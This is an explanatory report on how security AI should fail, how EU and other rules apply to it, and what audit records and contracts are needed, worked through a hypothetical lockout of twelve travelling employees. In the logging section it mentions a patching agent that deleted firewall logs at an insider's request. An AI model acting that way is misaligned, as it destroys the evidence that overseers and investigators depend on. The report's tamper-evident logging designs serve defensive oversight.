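| Risk score at sign-in | Demand a phishing-resistant check from everyone | Honest users lose half a minute and thieves still face a barrier |
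| The identity check itself | Refuse new sign-ins but keep existing sessions | Anyone at all could get in otherwise |
| Payment scoring | Release small payments to known payees and hold others | Most payments are genuine, but thieves will notice the gap |
| Security software on a computer | Keep the computer running and alert the SOC | A crash does certain harm to prevent an unlikely attack |
| Automated containment | Take no new actions and ask a person about existing ones | Releasing every isolated machine could free an intruder |

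The November 2025 outage included several of these cases. Cloudflare's sign-in product for companies refused nearly all new sign-ins, but people who had already signed in could keep working, and the failures didn't give anyone unauthorized access. Its email filter lost one source of information about suspicious addresses and kept running with somewhat less accurate spam detection. Only the website proxies failed in a clearly bad way, because nobody had decided what they should do when the file was unreadable.

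When a control fails closed for hours, people start to work around it. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for organisations that improvised during Cloudflare's outage, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether staff moved work to personal devices. A website that bypasses its filter to get back online has in effect failed open, without the limits of a planned fallback. The firm should write down the fallback beforehand, practise it, and give every emergency change an expiry date so that temporary bypasses don't stay open.

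## Meeting legal duties and keeping evidence of who decided what

An employee, a customer or a regulator may later ask who decided to bypass a broken filter or let a model suspend an account, and whether the firm was allowed to do so. No single law governs these decisions, so a European firm has to work out its duties from rules on AI, personal data, network security and finance. It can prove that it met them only with records it kept at the time.

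### How much of the field escapes the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, test accuracy, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list is exhaustive, and it doesn't include scoring a sign-in, isolating a laptop or holding a payment.

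The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain what that list covers. The Commission published them in May, and no final version had appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

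Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under the draft, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A tool that spots forged payslips in loan applications qualifies, even if the lender later uses its output in a credit decision. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify, because the Commission doesn't regard their work as detecting financial fraud, but they aren't listed anyway unless they also assess creditworthiness. The entry on life and health insurance has no fraud exception, so adding a fraud feature to a pricing model doesn't take it off the list, though a separate fraud detection system wouldn't be listed.

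Annex III does not cover identity checks whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It does list remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database without their active involvement. Rite Aid's search for shoplifters would probably have counted, and so would a passport gate that also checked each traveller's face against a police database. The legislators reasoned, and the European Commission repeats, that verification probably has only a minor impact on people's rights, while remote identification may process many people's data without their taking part.

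Whether a system is on the list depends on people's involvement, not on its error rate. In one of the Commission's examples, a power plant compares each face at the gate with a database of everyone allowed in. This system is not on the list because people knowingly step up to the camera. But with 1,000 people in the database, an intruder could have a one in ten chance of a false match, the same as the visitors in the earlier example.

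Another entry covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water and electricity. The Commission excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, such as software that detects unauthorised access or a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) that neutralises threats in real time. A safety component directly prevents physical harm, for instance by triggering a safe stop, and it is high-risk under this entry only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. The classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, not on what its mistakes could do, so a power company's security system could cause a blackout by mistakenly isolating a control server and still not be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that a system outside this entry may still be high-risk under the rules on regulated products.

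AI that monitors staff is closer to counting as high-risk. Annex III lists AI that monitors or evaluates workers, and the Commission's draft gives employee risk profiling as an example of what this may cover. That could include the behaviour analytics many security teams use. The draft excludes systems used only to protect the firm's property or for medical or safety purposes. But if the accounts clerk's line manager can use her sign-in times in an appraisal, the exclusion no longer applies, and a firm that gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under the Act. Software that recognises her typing rhythm could be prohibited if it also inferred her mood, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

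| Function | Usual position under the draft | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Outside | Searching for faces without people's active involvement |
| Threat detection | Outside | Using the same scores to appraise staff |
| Automated response | Outside | Also acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure |
| Fraud prevention | Outside | Also judging whether someone will repay a loan |

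Providers can't avoid high-risk status just by adding a human reviewer, since a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. Splitting a system into several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the Commission assesses linked components as a whole. DLA Piper (2026) warns that a provider that markets a general-purpose product for listed uses may not be able to avoid that status by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

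Two earlier cases show where disputes over Annex III are likely. The Commission treats the definitive suspension of a platform worker's account as ending the work relationship, which is a use listed in Annex III. The fraud exception applies only to the credit entry, so a platform that removes drivers for fraud, as Uber did, couldn't rely on it, although it could argue that its system exclusively protects company assets. Annex III also lists AI that public authorities use to reclaim essential benefits, which seems to describe Michigan's MiDAS. But the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so a European system like MiDAS might not be covered.

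### Whether the exclusions make sense, and why the rules are late

Nearly all of the security AI discussed so far therefore falls outside the high-risk rules. This is reasonable for detectors that only raise alarms, because their mistakes mostly waste analysts' time. Vendors would also respond more slowly to new attacks if they had to repeat a formal assessment after every significant change.

The exclusion is harder to defend for systems that deny people access to services. The European Commission counts a bank account as an essential private service in its explanation of the credit entry. A model is high-risk if it denies the clerk an account because she might not pay her debts, but not if it closes her account because it flags her as a money mule. She still loses the account in the second case, and may find it harder to open another.

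The duties for the few systems on the list are still a year away. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the regulation also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. Under the Act, a system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Security models change constantly, so vendors and regulators will probably disagree about which changes are significant.

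The legislators say that late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this lag helped to speed the Omnibus through, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. Companies had a fair complaint that they couldn't prepare for rules nobody had explained. But the people these systems judge, who did not cause the delay, have to wait 16 months longer for protection.

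The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Firms that provide or use AI previously had to ensure their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A SOC that trains its analysts to question an AI's verdict will satisfy either version.

The law already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. A European Union amendment has extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary, which could help people who are wrongly locked out. A firm that suspects its sign-in checks mostly lock out disabled employees may now have a clearer legal basis for using health data to find out. It should first try asking disabled staff to test the checks, which is less intrusive.

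Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models continue despite the delay, and that most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned.

### Data protection, network security and finance

A firm whose system isn't on the AI Act's list must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

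Automatically closing a bank account probably affects the customer significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but holding a payment for ten minutes probably doesn't. A person's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person really considers it, which Uber failed to show in its Amsterdam court case.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and lenders used its scores to accept or refuse them. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency wouldn't have to tell them.

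The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud scores. If a bank closes almost every account that scores above 0.9, the vendor may be making the decisions under Article 22, whatever its contract says. The court did not set a percentage at which a customer's reliance becomes strong. A cautious vendor should find out how its customers use the scores, and the bank should record how often its staff depart from them.

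NIS2, the EU's network security directive, applies through national laws to medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, and to some smaller ones. Management must approve and oversee security measures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. If a defensive AI isolates a hospital's servers by mistake and care stops, the hospital may have to report an incident caused by its own security system. The clerk's employer is probably too small for NIS2 to apply.

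Her bank comes under DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' digital resilience, which has applied since January 2025. Banks have to test their systems, keep a register of technology suppliers and report major incidents. A bank stays fully responsible for any function it outsources, and its contracts must contain certain terms, including the supplier's help during an incident. For important functions, the bank must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A small manufacturer isn't covered by DORA, so it has to negotiate for these terms itself.

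Bank supervisors elsewhere rely more on guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, set out principles for managing the risk of errors in models. The central principle was "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who didn't build a model examine it and have enough influence to get it changed. The principles covered models bought from vendors, so a bank couldn't excuse a bad fraud score by saying the vendor kept the formula secret. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank should record which version it followed when it validated each model.

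The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed AI-specific guidelines in November 2025. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate each by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and apply stricter controls to those with higher ratings. This approach suits security AI better than the EU's list of purposes because a fraud model that can close accounts would rate high for impact even though its purpose is security.

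### What NIST's voluntary profile adds

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the draft NIST guide that treats AI-enabled defence as a separate subject. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, the profile suggests which outcomes to prioritise and what to consider when AI is involved.

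The "Defend" part encourages organisations to look for ways AI can improve their security work and to understand the difficulties it brings. These difficulties include the risks of building AI into detection and response (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The clerk's employer could apply the six functions to its account-suspension system. Under "govern" it would name who is accountable for the system, under "respond" it would set out when the system may suspend someone, and under "recover" it would plan how to restore the clerk's access.

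The profile is voluntary and unfinished. Comments on the preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers a January workshop that gathered ideas for the next draft, where participants raised the need for consistent terms and a stable profile. A firm can use the draft as a checklist now, but a contractual promise of "compliance with the NIST profile" would mean little on its own, because the text may change and each organisation sets its own priorities under it.

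### The record of one lockout

These rules do little for someone who was locked out unless the firm can show what happened. Suppose the clerk's employer buys its identity service from a vendor and pays an outsourced SOC to monitor it. One Monday, the clerk and eleven colleagues are at a trade fair in Milan. Overnight, the vendor released a model that gives more weight to foreign addresses.

From 08:04 the system flags all twelve accounts. It suspends five, reaches its hourly limit and refers the other seven to the SOC. An analyst there, who can't see the firm's travel calendar, approves all seven suspensions in 90 seconds. Everyone has access again by 10:50, after the group has lost roughly 30 hours of work.

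A useful record of each suspension would contain the following.

| What to record | One of the seven approved suspensions |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Address in Milan, device, time, no trip in the calendar |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, with action at 0.85 |
| Versions | Model 7.3, installed at 02:10, and access policy 41 |
| Limits in force | Five suspensions an hour without approval, all five used |
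| Command and result | Suspend account, completed at 08:22 |
| Approver | The analyst's name, what she saw and how long she took |
| Override and reversal | Employee called at 08:31, access restored at 10:50 |

Without the versions, nobody could tell that the new model caused the surge. The approver's entry distinguishes the seven approved suspensions from the five automatic ones, and the two groups failed for different reasons. Kang and colleagues would also record the other actions the system evaluated, to show whether it suspended people when it could have used a step-up check instead.

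The record for a language-model agent also needs to include the prompt and the tools the agent used. Kang and colleagues suggest giving every model, prompt, policy and plug-in an identifier so that an investigator can trace a bad action back to the component that influenced it. De La Cruz and colleagues want evidence kept separate from the AI's interpretation of it. An agent's fluent summary can easily blur evidence, such as "sign-in from Milan", with an interpretation, such as "account compromised".

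The system must not be able to alter its own record. The patching agent in the Australian scenario deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to. A firm can send each log entry immediately to a separate store where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a hardware link that carries data in only one direction.

A hash chain makes tampering with a log visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 51. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every later entry and hide the change. To limit this, the firm can send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. An attacker could then rewrite at most the past hour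 of entries without creating a mismatch with the outsider's copy. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything.

In their audit, Kang and colleagues pass a deployment on evidence if at least 95% of the required records are available, though operators can choose another figure. An investigation that needs 20 records would therefore pass with 19, even if the missing one is the approval. A better rule would make a few records mandatory, including the model version and the approver.

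Like sign-in records, these logs need a deletion date, and it has to allow for late complaints. If the firm deletes the logs after 30 days and an employee challenges a warning on her file after 60, neither side will have the logs as evidence.

### Who was responsible for what

SecODD includes a scheme for dividing responsibility after an incident. For each party, Kang and colleagues record its role, its authority (what it could do), its duty (what it should have done) and the evidence that would show whether it met that duty. The table applies the scheme to the Milan lockout.

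| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, as deployer | Set limits and suspend the system's authority | Keep the travel calendar current and rehearse reversals | Dated versions of the limits, drill records |
| Vendor | Release and withdraw models | Test the new model on foreign sign-ins and disclose known limits | Model version, test reports, release time |
| Outsourced SOC | Approve, refuse or escalate | Check doubtful cases with the firm and preserve its records | Approval times, screens shown, escalation log |

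All three contributed. The manufacturer hadn't entered the trip, the vendor hadn't tested its model on groups of travellers, and the SOC approved seven suspensions in an average of 13 seconds each. Pairing authority with duty prevents a party from being blamed for something it had no power to change. The analyst had the authority to refuse but lacked the information to know she should, and only her employer and the manufacturer could have given her access to the calendar.

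The scheme fits an outsourced SOC less well than an in-house one. Kang and colleagues make the deployer responsible for approving high-impact actions and treat the SOC supervisor as part of the deployer. In this case the people approving actions work for another company, so the manufacturer has to state whether the SOC may approve actions on its behalf, and which ones.

Kang and colleagues also propose a Mitigation Safe Harbor, for which a deployment qualifies only if it meets all seven of their conditions. They require the full set only for systems that take high-impact actions, so a firm whose system suspends individual office accounts would be using it as a voluntary checklist. The results below assume some further facts about the case.

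| Condition | Result in the Milan lockout |
|---|---|
| Written limits with version numbers and a list of forbidden actions | Failed, because the limits had no rule for business trips |
| People who can authorise high-impact actions and review them in time | Failed, because the analyst lacked the calendar |
| Independent testing within those limits | Failed, because testers had seen only the previous model |
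| Logs that reveal tampering | Met |
| Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline | Met |
| Several ways to override the system, with regular rehearsals | Failed, because staff had rehearsed restoring only one account |
| Incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | Untestable, because there was no registry to report to |

The update condition shows a weakness in the list. The manufacturer met it by installing the new model promptly, and the new model caused the lockout. A firm that met this condition without a staged release would risk the same failures that brought down Cloudflare's customers. The condition should require the firm to check each update on a small group first and still install it by the deadline.

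Kang and colleagues combine the results into a measure of how strongly an incident points to the deployer:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if a condition failed)

P_int is the probability that a qualified person could have intervened in time. Each firm or sector chooses the weights α, β and γ. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the manufacturer's drills give a P_int of 0.8. If investigators count the missing trip as a breach of the limits, as Kang and colleagues do with the missing migration in their example, L is 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 out of a possible 3.

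The steps that produce the number are more informative than the number itself, which would still be 2.2 if one condition had failed instead of four. It also leaves out the vendor's untested model, because Kang and colleagues cover the other parties' shares in the table of roles. They say that L doesn't calculate damages and that meeting the seven conditions gives no legal immunity. A court could ignore both the number and the conditions, but a firm that can produce the evidence behind them will find it much easier to explain what it did.

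### What the contracts leave out

The manufacturer's suppliers might all have met their contracts that morning. The vendor promised 99.9% availability, and its service was available when it refused twelve honest people. The SOC promised to respond to requests within 15 minutes and responded in less than two. Neither promise covered whether the decision was right or how soon someone would reverse a wrong one.

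The manufacturer should therefore ask the SOC for a maximum time between an employee's call and restored access, and test that limit with drills. It should ask the vendor for advance notice of model changes, the version number with every score, and a way to return to the previous model. Each contract should specify who supplies the travel calendar, who tells locked-out employees what has happened, and how long each company keeps its records. All three companies need to use the same identifier for each event. Otherwise an investigator has to match three logs by timestamp, which is unreliable if the companies' clocks differ.

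A contract that caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees weakens the vendor's incentive to be careful, just as having few assets does in Shavell's model. A small buyer probably can't remove the cap, but it may be able to exempt from it any losses caused by a model that the vendor released without testing, or at least choose a vendor that publishes its test results.

The timing of legal duties matters when a firm writes these clauses, because each of the main legal instruments includes some duties that the firm must meet before the system acts and others that begin only afterwards.

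| Source of the duty | Before the system acts | After it acts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a valid exception and safeguards ready | Let the person reach a human and contest the decision |
| NIS2 | Put security measures in place | Report significant incidents, starting within 24 hours |
| DORA | Test systems and agree the required contract terms | Report major incidents |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Have independent people validate the model | Monitor its results |
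| AI Act, for high-risk systems only | Assess the system and build in logs and oversight | Monitor it and report serious incidents |

The duties in the last column are hard to meet unless suppliers prepare early. A hospital can't send a warning within 24 hours of a mistaken isolation if its outsourced SOC takes two days to report it, so the SOC's contract should require notice within an hour or two. If a vendor won't promise to keep records long enough, a firm can copy them into its own store every hour, provided it checks before signing that the product can export scores and model versions.
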